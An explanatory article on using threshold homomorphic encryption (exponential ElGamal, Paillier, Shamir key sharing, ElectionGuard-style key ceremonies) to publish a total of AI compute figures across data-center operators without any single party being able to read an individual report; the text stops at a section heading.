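# Threshold homomorphic encryption for summing compute figures without a single decryptor

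## What compute reports are and how encrypted figures are added

Threshold homomorphic encryption lets several organizations publish the sum of their secret numbers without showing the numbers to anyone. It combines homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers while they stay encrypted, with threshold decryption. Threshold decryption splits the decryption key among several parties, so that some minimum number of them must cooperate to decrypt anything. Two classical encryption schemes, exponential ElGamal and Paillier, work well when the only arithmetic needed is addition, and cryptographers know how to split the key for both.

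The figures measure compute, the processing power that data centers supply for training and running AI models. Governments have begun to regulate AI partly by how much compute it uses, and the companies that know the figures have reasons to keep them private. Nobody appears to have deployed a split-key system for summing compute figures, so the evidence on how such systems behave comes from elections, network measurement, hospitals and internet infrastructure.

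### What operators would report

An operator (a cloud or data-center company) can count its compute in floating-point operations (FLOP) or chip-hours. A FLOP is a single calculation on a chip, typically one multiplication or addition, and a chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Chip-hours are easier to meter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls them the industry's standard billing metric. It suggests checking them with electricity meters on the power unit that feeds each server, and protecting the meters with tamper-evident packaging and cameras.

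Converting chip-hours to FLOP requires some assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calls this "compute accounting" and describes two versions. The theoretical version multiplies each chip's peak speed by the time a customer had the chip and by an assumed utilization, the fraction of peak speed that real work achieves. Billing records are enough for this. The empirical version uses performance counters on the chips or, failing that, power draw and network traffic. Heim, Fist and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at 34% utilization, or about 130 million chip-hours. That seems like too many chips, since at the H100's listed peak of just under 10^15 16-bit operations per second, the same fleet would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations. A gap of that size is acceptable in a rough estimate, but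 it would make a total across operators unreliable. Reporting rules would have to fix the peak speed, number format and utilization, or the operators would be adding figures in different units.

Heim and colleagues mention that an authority could use the total to understand national compute trends, for instance when deciding how to distribute public computing resources, and to learn about environmental impact. An authority could also check the total against the number of chips it believes exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related check in which data centers keep a registry of what their chips did and then show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

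The total is much less useful for policing individual models, because a sum over a whole industry cannot show whether one training run crossed a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. Those four prohibit training outright starting at between 10^24 and 10^27 FLOP, depending on the proposal.

Operators have commercial reasons to keep their compute figures secret. A rival who compares a company's quarterly figure with its known chip purchases can estimate how full the company's data centers are. Promises of confidentiality give limited protection because whoever receives information controls what happens to it next, which *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, by Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, describes as the "copy problem". Bringing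 in a trusted overseer creates another party that knows everything and must itself be watched. Divvi Up's *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here* argues that readable data also burdens the recipient, who must defend it against breaches and subpoenas.

Employers have faced a very similar problem with payroll data. The Open Data Institute (ODI) in London describes a pay-gap analysis whose organizers had struggled to find a trusted third party to hold the figures. A Boston University protocol let them combine the payrolls without any business handing over its own, so no business was exposed to commercial or legal risk.

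Current rules instead send readable figures to a single recipient. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, and Annex XI lists training compute among the facts that developers must document for the Commission's AI Office. The office has enforced the rules for such models since 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. These European figures describe single models and come from developers. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closer to collecting figures from operators. It set reporting requirements for large training runs and for cloud companies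 hosting very large clusters, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on self-reported compute, with no independent technical check that the figures are right.

### Four operators and one total

Suppose four operators each count the compute they used in one quarter, in whole units of 10^21 FLOP. Operator A used 41,200 units, B used 18,750, C 9,300 and D 2,400. The total is 71,650 units, or 7.165 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly what 43,000 H100s do in 90 days, using Heim and colleagues' conversion.

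Each operator's report for the quarter is its encrypted compute figure. The aim is that no single party can read any report, including the regulator, the auditor, the other operators and whoever runs the computer that adds the figures. But if enough of the right parties agree, they can decrypt the total.

The scheme starts from ordinary public-key encryption, in which a public key encrypts data and a matching private key decrypts it. An organization can give everyone the public key and still be the only one able to read what they send. All four operators use the same public key to produce ciphertexts, which are long numbers that look random to anyone without the private key.

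In an additively homomorphic scheme, the product of two ciphertexts also decrypts to the sum of the two hidden numbers. This works because multiplying powers of the same base adds their exponents, as in 2^3 × 2^4 = 2^7. Both ElGamal (in its exponential form) and Paillier put the secret number in an exponent, so multiplying ciphertexts adds the secrets. Multiplying A's report by B's gives a ciphertext of 59,950, and multiplying that by C's and D's gives a ciphertext of 71,650. This step needs no key, so anyone can do it or repeat it to check the result.

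Each encryption hides the compute figure in an exponent and mixes in a fresh random number, which decryption removes. Without the random number, the same figure would always give the same ciphertext. Compute figures are whole numbers up to perhaps 100,000, so an attacker could then encrypt every possible figure with the public key and look for a match.

So far this solves only part of the problem, because whoever holds the private key can decrypt Operator D's report as easily as the total.

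### Splitting a key with a straight line

The remedy is to ensure that nobody holds the whole private key. *Realistic versus Rational Secret Sharing* (2019) gives two motives for splitting a decryption key among several participants, and both apply to a compute total: people may distrust any one decryption device, and a message may be meant for a group rather than an individual.

The standard way to split a secret number comes from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who published it in 1979. It rests on the fact that two points fix a straight line while one point does not. Take a toy example in which all arithmetic is modulo 97, so that numbers wrap around to 0 on reaching 97. (Real systems use primes with dozens or hundreds of digits.) Let the secret be 42. Pick a slope at random, say 17, and draw the line 42 + 17x. The secret is its height at x = 0. The shares are its heights at 1, 2 and 3:

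- first share: 42 + 17 = 59
- second share: 42 + 34 = 76
- third share: 42 + 51 = 93

Any two shares recover the secret. Stepping back along the line from the first two shares gives 2 × 59 − 76 = 42. The second and third give 3 × 76 − 2 × 93 = 42, and the first and third give (3 × 59 − 93) / 2 = 42.

Someone who holds only the share 59 learns nothing about the secret. For each possible secret from 0 to 96, exactly one slope makes the line pass through 59. A secret of 42 needs slope 17, a secret of 0 needs slope 59, and a secret of 58 needs slope 1. Since the slope was chosen at random, all 97 secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power the holder has.

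This is a 2-of-3 arrangement. A 3-of-n arrangement uses a parabola instead of a line, since it takes three points to fix a parabola. In general, t-of-n uses a polynomial of degree t − 1. When the secret is a decryption key, each piece is called a key share, and each party with a piece is a key-holder. A quorum is a set of key-holders with the size or composition required to decrypt. The public key that goes with the split private key is called the joint public key.

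Reassembling the private key to open even one total would ruin the scheme, because somebody would then have the whole key. Key-holders instead use their shares without revealing them. To decrypt an ElGamal ciphertext, the owner of an unsplit key raises one part of it, c, to the power of the key, giving c^42 with the toy key. When the key is split, the first key-holder computes c^59 and the second computes c^76, and each publishes the result, called a partial decryption. Anyone can then square the first and divide by the second. The exponents combine as 2 × 59 − 76, which leaves c^42 (provided that exponents also wrap around at 97). The key itself never appears on any machine. Paillier needs a more awkward version of the same method.

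One weakness of the toy example is that whoever drew the line knew the secret. Real systems either rely on that party to delete it or use a protocol in which the key-holders build the line jointly and nobody learns the secret.

Shamir's method could also split the compute figures themselves, without encryption. *Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) describes Paillier encryption and Shamir sharing as two standard approaches to a similar problem, in which a coordinator needs only the sum of industrial plants' demand figures. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gives an example of an even simpler kind of sharing in its guidance *Secure multiparty computation (SMPC)*. Three parties have spent £10,000, £15,000 and £20,000. Each splits its figure into three random-looking pieces, keeps one and sends one to each of the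 others. Each then adds up the pieces it holds. The three partial sums are £14,000, £13,000 and £18,000, which add up to the total of £45,000.

That takes little computation and is easy to follow. But for compute reporting, every operator has to send new pieces to several recipients through private channels every quarter, and outsiders cannot easily check whether the addition was honest. With a split key, the key-holders do the sharing once, during setup. After that, each operator publicly posts one ciphertext per quarter.

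### What everyone can check

The four operators post their reports on a bulletin board, a public, append-only record of signed reports and proofs. The regulator multiplies the reports together, and any operator that doubts the result can repeat the multiplication.

The board matters for secrecy as well as honesty. A ciphertext of the total and a ciphertext of Operator D's figure are mathematically the same kind of object, so a quorum that can open the first can open the second. Before applying its share, each key-holder therefore has to use the board to check for itself that the ciphertext is the product of all four reports. Splitting the key prevents one dishonest or careless key-holder from opening a report alone.

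Encryption also gives operators new ways to cheat. Operator D could encrypt −30,000 instead of 2,400. The total would decrypt to 39,250, which is plausible, and nobody could tell who had lowered it. The defense is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a statement about hidden values is true and reveals nothing else about them. Here, each operator would supply a range proof, showing that the number in its report lies between 0 and, say, 100,000. The technique also works for much more complex statements. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) uses it to let an auditor check claims about a language model's training without seeing the model's weights or repeating the computation. However, a range proof shows only that D's figure is possible. If D ran 2,400 units and encrypted 1,200, the proof would still be valid, so meters and inspections still matter.

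### The nearest proposals for compute

Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to keep records for regulators. They see a need for figures from more than one company, because a customer could split a model's training between two providers and stay under the reporting threshold at each. In their scheme, the authorities would receive readable records.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes an algorithm for catching that customer. It collects all of a customer's jobs that might be training, including jobs as small as 10^24 operations where the reporting line is 10^26. It adds up those that run one after another, or that run in parallel while exchanging a lot of data, and flags the customer if the sum or the speed is too high. This assumes that providers share job-level data with each other or with a central regulator, under customer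 identifiers instead of legal names. Those identifiers probably would not do much to hide who the customers are, because so few companies can afford frontier training. An encrypted total could not replace the job-level data, because the algorithm also needs start times and traffic volumes.

The hardware proposal in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match in what it discloses. It describes AI chips sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that issues signed receipts. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z FLOP to a result, their receipts can be combined into one for X + Y + Z, which can be reduced to "less than L". The verifier sees only that final statement. Secrecy depends on the enclosure withstanding attack, possibly by a state, whereas with a split key it would depend on the key-holders not colluding.

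Ansari's April 2026 survey of 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware does not include a split-key total. Ansari rates providers' own metadata and billing records as deployable today but notes that they do not extend to aggregation across providers. The survey does include split cryptographic control for a different purpose, which is to require several governments to sign before a large training run could start. Ansari classes that use as speculative, with no prototype.

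The system with the most similar cryptography is *Penrose* (McDougall, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), which lets chip designers learn how customers use their graphics processors (GPUs). Each GPU's software encrypts counts from the chip's performance counters with Paillier. An aggregation server multiplies the ciphertexts without being able to read them, and the chip designer decrypts the sums. In the paper's simulations, one rented server costing about $6,000 a year can handle 100,000 GPUs, so adding quarterly reports from a handful of operators would be no burden.

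But the designer holds the entire private key. Penrose's privacy therefore depends on the aggregation server and the designer not colluding, since the designer could read any single user's ciphertext that the server passed along. Penrose reduces this risk by sending the data through the Tor anonymity network, so that the designer would not know whose counts they were. Four operators who sign their reports could not be anonymous in this way, because the group is small and the signatures identify them. They would need the private key to be split so that no single party could decrypt a report, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a specification for a compute total that works that way.

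## Exponential ElGamal in ElectionGuard, with a key split among guardians

Microsoft started ElectionGuard, an open-source software project for verifiable elections, in 2018. It adds encrypted votes as the four operators would add encrypted compute figures, and it splits the decryption key among several key-holders, called guardians. Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues (2024) set out the design in *ElectionGuard*, and three of them also wrote version 2.1 of the specification, the newest on ElectionGuard's official list. Most encrypted votes are a 0 or a 1, but a compute figure can run to tens of thousands, which makes the last step of decryption harder and the range proofs longer.

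### Encrypting and adding

Everyone first agrees on a large prime p and a number g, and does all arithmetic modulo p. The powers of g return to 1 every q steps, so exponents wrap around at q, which is called the order of g. The private key is a random number s below q, and the public key is K = g^s. Computing K from s is quick, but recovering s from K requires solving the discrete logarithm problem, which ordinary computers can't feasibly do when the numbers are large enough.

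To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a fresh random number r and publishes the pair (g^r, g^m × K^r), in which K^r masks g^m. Anyone who has s can compute the mask from the first component, since (g^r)^s = (g^s)^r = K^r, and then divide the second component by it to get g^m. Multiplying two pairs component by component adds their random numbers and adds their figures, so the result is an ordinary encryption of the sum of the figures.

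A toy version with p = 23 and g = 2 is small enough to check by hand. The order of 2 is 11:

| Exponent | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 modulo 23 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 1 |

If the private key is 7, then K = 13. Operator A encrypts 4 with r = 5 and gets (9, 16 × 4), which is (9, 18). Operator B encrypts 2 with r = 9 and gets (6, 4 × 3), which is (6, 12). The product of the two reports is (9 × 6, 18 × 12), or (8, 9). Decryption raises 8 to the power 7, which gives a mask of 12, and then divides 9 by 12. The answer is 18, since 12 × 18 = 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. The table shows that 18 is 2^6, so the sum is 6.

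The choice of g affects whether ciphertexts leak information. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, illustrates basic ElGamal with the same prime but with g = 5, whose powers include all 22 nonzero numbers modulo 23, and a public key of 8. Those numbers are fine for showing the arithmetic, but in the exponential version they would reveal whether a figure is odd or even. Because 8 is a square modulo 23 and 5 is not, the second half of a ciphertext, 5^m × 8^r, would be a square exactly when m is even, and anyone can easily test for squares. With g = 2, the test gives the same result for every figure because every power of 2 is a square modulo 23.

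Real systems avoid the leak by giving g a prime order q. In ElectionGuard, p has 4,096 bits and q is 2^256 − 189. Because q is much smaller than p, the exponents are short, which makes encryption faster. In December 2026, cryptographers issued warnings that reopened the question of which sizes are safe. Most of the digits of p come from the natural logarithm of 2, partly to rule out a special form that would make discrete logarithms easier to compute.

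The random number r must be kept as secret as the figure itself. Someone who learns that A used r = 5 can compute the mask 13^5 = 4 from the public key, divide 18 by it, and read A's report without any key share. Benaloh and colleagues point out that guardians can do nothing about this kind of leak. An operator could also reveal r deliberately to let an inspector read one old report. ElectionGuard 2.1 opens test ballots in a similar way.

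### Finding the total

Decryption yields g^total, so someone still has to find the exponent to learn the total. In the toy example, the exponent could be read from the table, but with a 4,096-bit prime it has to be searched for. An early web version of ElectionGuard's specification lists three methods: trying every possible value, looking it up in a table prepared in advance, or using baby-step giant-step, which Daniel Shanks published in 1971.

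Baby-step giant-step writes the unknown total, if it is below 2^32, as 65,536 × i + j, where i and j are both below 65,536 (2^16). The computer first stores the powers of g from g^0 to g^65,535, which are the baby steps. It then divides g^total repeatedly by g^65,536, checking after each of these giant steps whether the result is in the store. After i divisions the result is g^j, which is in the store. This takes about 2^16 stored values and at most about 2^16 giant steps, while trying every total in turn could take over four billion steps. At 512 bytes per value, the store takes up about 34 megabytes.

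The four operators would need much less. If each may report up to 100,000 units of 10^21 FLOP, the total cannot exceed 400,000, and a store of 633 powers is enough. Their total of 71,650 is 113 × 633 + 121, so the search would end after 113 giant steps.

If the operators had reported in single FLOP, the total would be about 7.2 × 10^25. The search would need around 8.5 trillion stored values, which would fill over four petabytes at full length, and as many steps. The extra digits would be finer than any operator can measure. Whole chip-hours would work well. On Heim and colleagues' conversion, the same total is about 93 million chip-hours, which could grow 46-fold before reaching 2^32.

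A hostile operator could also make the search fail. If Operator D encrypted a random 70-digit number, the key-holders would decrypt correctly but never find the exponent, and they could not tell from the failure that D was responsible. This is another reason for reports to include range proofs, which the key-holders should check before decrypting.

ElectionGuard now uses a slightly different form, (g^r, K^(r+m)), which puts the vote m in an exponent of the joint public key K instead of g. According to Benaloh and colleagues, this doesn't affect security, saves one exponentiation, and speeds up encrypting a vote and generating its proof by 13%. Decryption then gives K^total, so a table of powers computed in advance for one joint public key can't be reused with another.

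### The key ceremony

So far one person has held the private key, 7. In the key ceremony, the guardians produce the same public key, 13, without anyone knowing the 7. In this example, the guardians are a regulator, an auditor and one operator, and any two of them can decrypt together.

Each guardian first picks a secret line, using arithmetic modulo 11 because exponents wrap around there. The regulator picks 3 + 2x, the auditor 5 + 8x and the operator 10 + 4x. Each then commits to its two numbers by publishing 2 raised to each of them. The regulator publishes 8 and 4, the auditor 9 and 3, and the operator 12 and 16. At real sizes, a commitment does not reveal the number behind it, but the guardian can no longer change that number. Each guardian also publishes a key for receiving private messages and, for each commitment, a Schnorr proof that it knows the hidden exponent.

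The regulator next computes the shares of its key, which are the heights of its line at 1, 2 and 3, and gets 5, 7 and 9. It keeps the 5 and sends the 7 to the auditor and the 9 to the operator, each encrypted so that only the recipient can read it. The others do the same with their lines.

The auditor can check that its share, 7, is correct without knowing the regulator's line. Because the auditor sits at x = 2, 2^7 must equal the regulator's first commitment times the square of the second, and a wrong share would fail this test. Here 2^7 and 8 × 4^2 are both 128, which is 13 modulo 23.

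If every check passes, the joint public key is the product of the first commitments, 8 × 9 × 12 = 864, which leaves 13. The matching private key is 3 + 5 + 10 = 18, which wraps around to 7, but nobody computes it because no one has all three numbers. Each guardian adds up the values it holds, including its own, to get its key share. The regulator's share is 10, the auditor's is 2 and the operator's is 5. These are the values at x = 1, 2 and 3 of the line 7 + 3x, which is the sum of the three secret lines.

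The remaining danger is that guardians may receive different information during key generation. In an online discussion, Teague (2021), in *Key-generation verification in the spec*, pointed out that ElectionGuard's specification assumed a broadcast channel, while the software passed commitments from one guardian to another. A guardian could therefore send different commitments to different guardians. Teague also wanted more detail on how to detect and respond to misbehavior.

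In the 2024 design, each guardian's software displays a hash (a short fingerprint) of all the ceremony data it had at the end of the ceremony, and each guardian compares this with the published record. The comparison also stops a dishonest administrator from inventing a set of guardians and running the ceremony alone. ElectionGuard's guardians do not sign their messages, but a regulator, an auditor and cloud companies could, because they already have ways to authenticate signatures. Signing would make it easier to prove who sent each message.

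When a check fails, a guardian complains. Early drafts of the ElectionGuard specification had the accused guardian reveal the disputed share, and removed that guardian if the share was still wrong. Now the guardians stop, investigate outside the protocol and start again, replacing anyone they find to have cheated. Benaloh and colleagues argue that a cheat gains little by forcing a restart, since no one has encrypted anything yet. That is probably right for an election with a fixed date. But an operator that would prefer never to report compute gains from delay, and under this rule one guardian can block the key ceremony for as long as it remains a guardian.

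The cryptographer Torben Pedersen's original protocol, on which ElectionGuard's is based, assumes an honest majority so that the participants can always finish. ElectionGuard allows a quorum of any size up to all n guardians, because its designers worry more about guardians who decrypt too much than about guardians who refuse to decrypt. If all n must take part, the guardians can skip the share exchange, as in the voting system Helios, where each trustee posts only a public key and a proof. But then one lost share makes the total unreadable.

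### The guardian who speaks last

Pedersen's protocol was already in wide use when Gennaro, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Rabin found a flaw in it in 1999. A participant who waits for the others' commitments can influence the joint public key. In the toy ceremony, the operator sees the regulator's 8 and the auditor's 9, whose product leaves a remainder of 3. If the operator commits to its original secret, 10, the joint public key is 13. If it wants an even key, it can change its secret to 9, and the key becomes 3 × 6 = 18. With numbers of realistic size, the last participant to commit can keep trying secrets until the key has the property it wants, such as a particular last digit. Each additional binary digit it wants to fix doubles the work.

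Making everyone publish simultaneously does not prevent this. In the 1999 attack, two participants collude. The first sends out enough bad shares that one more complaint would get them expelled. Once all the commitments are public, the second decides whether to make that complaint, so the pair can choose between a key that includes the first participant's contribution and one that doesn't. This lets them make the key's last bit 0 three-quarters of the time instead of half.

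This bias does not give anyone the private key. In a joint ElGamal ciphertext, the mask K^r is the product of one mask for each guardian's contribution. A corrupt guardian can remove its own mask, but an honest guardian chose its number at random and keeps it secret, so its mask stays in place whatever the last speaker chose. Benaloh and colleagues use this idea to prove that if ordinary ElGamal is secure, so is ElGamal with ElectionGuard's joint public key, even when an attacker controls one guardian fewer than the quorum. The proof assumes that the attacker chooses which guardians to corrupt before the ceremony.

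The bias does break any argument that relies on a uniformly random key. In *Secure Distributed Key Generation for Discrete-Log Based Cryptosystems*, the journal version of the 1999 work with Rabin, Gennaro, Jarecki and Krawczyk (2007) note that some threshold signature schemes run the same protocol again to make a one-time random number for each signature. In some schemes, bias in those numbers exposes the signing key after enough signatures. But they also find that Pedersen's protocol is good enough for certain systems, including threshold Schnorr signatures.

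In a similar but much worse attack, the last guardian picks a private key x and publishes g^x divided by the product of the others' commitments. The joint public key is then g^x, so that guardian can decrypt everything alone. In a 2-of-3 ceremony, the share checks prevent this. Two valid shares determine the guardian's line, so to produce them it would have to know the exponent behind its published value, which it cannot compute. In a 3-of-3 ceremony, the line is replaced by a parabola, which two shares do not determine, so the attack would pass the share checks. The Schnorr proofs prevent it because the guardian cannot prove that it knows the exponent.

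Gennaro and colleagues remove the bias itself by changing the order of the steps, which requires more communication. The participants first share their secrets under a different kind of commitment, which contains no information about the hidden number. They reveal the values that make up the public key only after they have settled which participants to include. A participant who then refuses to reveal gains nothing, because the others rebuild its contribution from the shares they hold.

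Fedimint, a system in which groups of guardians hold bitcoin jointly, already uses a partial remedy that takes less work. Its documentation, *Distributed Key Generation*, has each guardian first broadcast a hash of its commitments and reveal them only once all the hashes are in. This removes the advantage of going last. A guardian who dislikes the key can still abort the ceremony by sending something that does not match its hash, but everybody would see it happen. ElectionGuard leaves out the hash round because its security proof holds without one. For a compute total, the extra round would add a few seconds to a ceremony that might take place once a year, so it seems worth having even if nobody can name an attack it prevents.

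### Decrypting when a guardian is missing

ElectionGuard 2.1 requires guardians to verify the election record before they decrypt. They check that the ciphertext is on the published list for decryption and that the ballots were added correctly. They also check that every ballot has a valid proof and a unique identifier, which guards against one voter resubmitting a copy of another's ciphertext. For compute reports, the identifier would have to tie each report to its operator and quarter.

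If the auditor is unavailable, the regulator and the operator each partially decrypt the product of A's and B's reports, (8, 9). The regulator raises 8 to its share, 10, and gets 3. The operator raises 8 to its share, 5, and gets 16.

To combine the partial decryptions, anyone can compute a Lagrange weight for each guardian, which determines how much its share counts towards the height of the line at 0. The weight for the guardian at position i is the product of j / (j − i) over the positions j of all the other guardians taking part. For positions 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, which modulo 11 are 7 and 5. Raising each partial decryption to its weight and multiplying the results gives 3^7 × 16^5 = 2 × 6 = 12. This is the same mask the private key 7 produced earlier, so dividing 9 by 12 again gives 18, or 2^6.

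If the auditor had been present and the operator absent, only the weights would have changed. An early version of ElectionGuard handled absences more awkwardly because guardians decrypted with their own original secrets. When one was missing, the others had to construct its partial decryption share from the backups it had given them. Now each guardian uses the sum of everything it received in the ceremony, and any quorum can decrypt.

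### Proving that a partial decryption is right

A dishonest guardian could produce a false total that looks plausible. If the operator publishes 1 instead of 16, the combined mask becomes 2, and 9 divided by 2 is 16, or 2^4, so the total comes out as 4 instead of 6. The operator can lower the total by a chosen amount by multiplying its partial decryption by the right power of g, without knowing the real total or anyone else's share.

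A Chaum–Pedersen proof prevents this. It shows that two published numbers hide the same exponent. For the regulator, the first number is 2 raised to its key share, which is 12, and anyone can compute that from the commitments of the ceremony. The second is its partial decryption, 8 raised to the same share, which is 3. The proof goes as follows:

1. The regulator picks a random number, say 4, and publishes 2^4 = 16 and 8^4 = 2.
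2. It receives a challenge, say 3.
3. It answers with 4 − 3 × 10, which is 7 modulo 11.
4. A checker confirms that 2^7 × 12^3 leaves 16 and that 8^7 × 3^3 leaves 2, matching the two numbers from the first step.

If the regulator gave a false partial decryption, it could pass the check on at most one of the 11 possible challenges here, or one of about 2^256 at full size. Its answer reveals nothing about the regulator's share, because the random number 4 hides the share. But if a guardian used the same random number in two proofs, anyone could find its share by solving two simple equations.

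In practice, the guardian computes the challenge itself by hashing its first-step numbers together with the statement it wants to prove, so it cannot choose a convenient challenge. Leaving part of this input out of the hash can allow faulty proofs, a flaw found in Helios.

ElectionGuard also merges the guardians' proofs into one. Each guardian first publishes a hash of its two random powers, then reveals them, and everyone multiplies the guardians' powers together. The guardians all use one common challenge, which each adjusts by its Lagrange weight, and the sum of their answers is a single proof for the joint public key. Benaloh and colleagues chose this design to keep verification easy, since outsiders don't have to account for weights or missing guardians.

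It also hides which guardians took part. That is harmless in a small town's election, but operators might well want public evidence of whether the auditor took part when the regulator decrypted the total. A compute system would do better to publish each key-holder's proof separately. The extra checking would be trivial with only a handful of key-holders and one total per quarter.

The same technique provides the range proofs. A ciphertext encrypts 0 if its two halves are powers of g and K with the same exponent, and it encrypts 1 if that is true after dividing the second half by g. A Chaum–Pedersen proof can show either one. To prove that one of them holds without showing which, the voter's device fakes a proof of the false statement by choosing its challenge in advance. The two challenges must add up to the hash, which fixes the other challenge, so the device must give a real proof of the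 other statement.

Such a proof takes 128 bytes for two permitted values. Benaloh and colleagues extend it to any range, but its size grows with the number of permitted values. For compute figures from 0 to 100,000, it would be about 6.4 megabytes. An operator could instead encrypt each of the 17 binary digits of its figure separately and prove that each is 0 or 1. Anyone could then combine the encrypted digits into an encryption of the full figure. The whole report would be about 20 kilobytes. This method permits figures up to 131,071, which is close enough to the intended limit of 100,000.

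### ElectionGuard in real elections

Benaloh and colleagues describe eight uses up to the middle of 2024, and give vote counts for four of them.

| Where | When | What ElectionGuard did | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulton, Wisconsin | February 2020 | Encrypted votes made on touchscreens | 398 |
| Inyo County, California | November 2020 | Protected ballots during an audit | Not given |
| US House Democratic caucus | Late 2020 | Remote leadership votes by phone | Not given |
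| Neuilly-sur-Seine, France | Since late 2021 | Civic votes | Not given |
| Preston, Idaho | November 2022 | Encrypted votes at a ballot scanner | 111 |
| College Park, Maryland | November 2023 | Encrypted votes in a city election | 1,468 |
| Utah | November 2023 | Checked ballots returned electronically | 514 |
| Concordium, a blockchain company | June 2024 | Internal election | Not given |

The encrypted tallies matched the hand counts in both Fulton and Preston. In Fulton the two differed by one vote at first, until a recount found a paper ballot in the wrong pile. In Preston the scanner's own count matched as well.

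The key splitting is less convincing. The paper doesn't give the number of guardians, but ElectionGuard's *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*, a January 2023 report on Preston by Microsoft and its partners, lists two, a former county clerk and a former member of the Election Oversight Committee. With two guardians, a quorum of one would let either decrypt alone, and a quorum of two would prevent decryption if either were unavailable.

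The organizers copied each private key to a thumb drive in case a device broke. Each guardian's device and drive went into a safe that opened with that guardian's fingerprint, but the election administrator kept all the safes. The devices were never connected to the internet, which protected them from outsiders, but the guardians had little protection against the administrator beyond the locks on the safes.

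Benaloh and colleagues report that technical experts who watched several of these elections saw guardians follow the organizers' instructions "essentially blindly", using hardware and software the organizers provided. A malicious organizer could have supplied software that leaked every share. In *REACTIVE* (2024), Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira concede that human trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly, and reconsider whether elections should rely on them.

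A regulator, an audit firm and a cloud company would be better placed than two volunteers in Idaho, because they employ security staff and have reasons to distrust one another. But they would lose much of that advantage if they all installed the same program from one supplier. In 2024, ElectionGuard's website linked to six independent programs for checking results, but to only one independent version of the complete system, which includes the software that creates and uses key shares.

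## Threshold Paillier from Damgård and Jurik to today

Exponential ElGamal works only when the total is small enough to find by searching. Pascal Paillier published a scheme in 1999 that gives the total directly, even if it has hundreds of digits. But its private key comes from two secret primes, and splitting the key is harder when no key-holder may learn them.

### Encrypting and adding

The public key is a number N, the product of two large primes p and q. To encrypt a figure m, an operator picks a fresh random number r and computes

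c = (1 + N)^m × r^N mod N²

The first factor, (1 + N)^m, encodes the figure m. It expands to 1 + mN plus multiples of N², which are zero modulo N². Anyone who sees 1 + mN can subtract 1 and divide by N to get m, so the second factor, r^N, masks that value.

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the exponents of 1 + N and multiplies the two random numbers, so the product is an ordinary encryption of the sum. A sum wraps around only if it reaches N, which has over 900 decimal digits at realistic sizes.

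An encryption is an Nth power modulo N² exactly when the encrypted figure is 0. The scheme's security rests on the assumption that nobody can tell Nth powers from other numbers without knowing p and q. In *A Generalisation, a Simplification and Some Applications of Paillier's Probabilistic Public-Key System*, Damgård and Jurik (2001) show that using 1 + N as the base does not weaken security, so the public key can consist of N alone.

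A toy version with N = 77 shows the arithmetic but gives no security, since anyone can factor 77 into 7 × 11. All ciphertexts are then numbers modulo 77², which is 5,929. Suppose operators A and B report in thousands of units, as 41 and 19:

- A picks r = 2. The first factor is 1 + 41 × 77 = 3,158, the mask 2^77 leaves 3,791, and their product leaves 1,327.
- B picks r = 3. The first factor is 1,464, the mask leaves 3,155, and their product leaves 229.

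Multiplying the two reports, 1,327 × 229, leaves 1,504. This should be an encryption of 60.

### A secret exponent that is safe to use in public

Decryption has to remove the mask. Let λ be the least common multiple of p − 1 and q − 1, which is 30 in the toy case. Raising any mask r^N to the power λ gives 1 modulo N². So the owner of an unsplit key computes 1,504^30 modulo N² and gets 2,234, or 1 + 29 × 77. This step also multiplies the total by 30, so the owner divides 29 by 30 modulo 77 and gets 60.

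An owner who knows p and q can decrypt faster by working modulo p² and q² separately, as *Cost-Effective Optimization and Implementation of the CRT-Paillier Decryption Algorithm for Enhanced Performance* (2025) describes. The shorter numbers cut the work to about a quarter. Holders of a split key can't use this shortcut, because anyone who knows p and q can decrypt everything alone.

The key holders can't simply split λ either. Their partial decryptions would combine in public to give c^λ, and anyone who already knew the plaintext could then work out λ. In the toy case, dividing 29 by the known total of 60 modulo 77 gives λ = 30. Damgård and Jurik warn that this leak would break the system completely.

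Fouque, Poupard and Stern (2001), in *Sharing Decryption in the Context of Voting or Lotteries*, published the first threshold version of Paillier. They hide the secret exponent by multiplying it by a random number, and they add a value to the public key that lets anyone undo the effect on the plaintext. Damgård and Jurik, working independently, found a neater solution, choosing an exponent d that is a multiple of λ and leaves remainder 1 when divided by N. This exponent removes the encryption mask and leaves the total unchanged, so the published result does not depend on λ.

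For N = 77, that exponent is 540, which is both 18 × 30 and 7 × 77 + 1. Raising 1,504 to the power 540 modulo 77² gives 4,621, which is 1 + 60 × 77, so the total is 60, found without a lookup table or a search.

### Dividing when nobody knows the order

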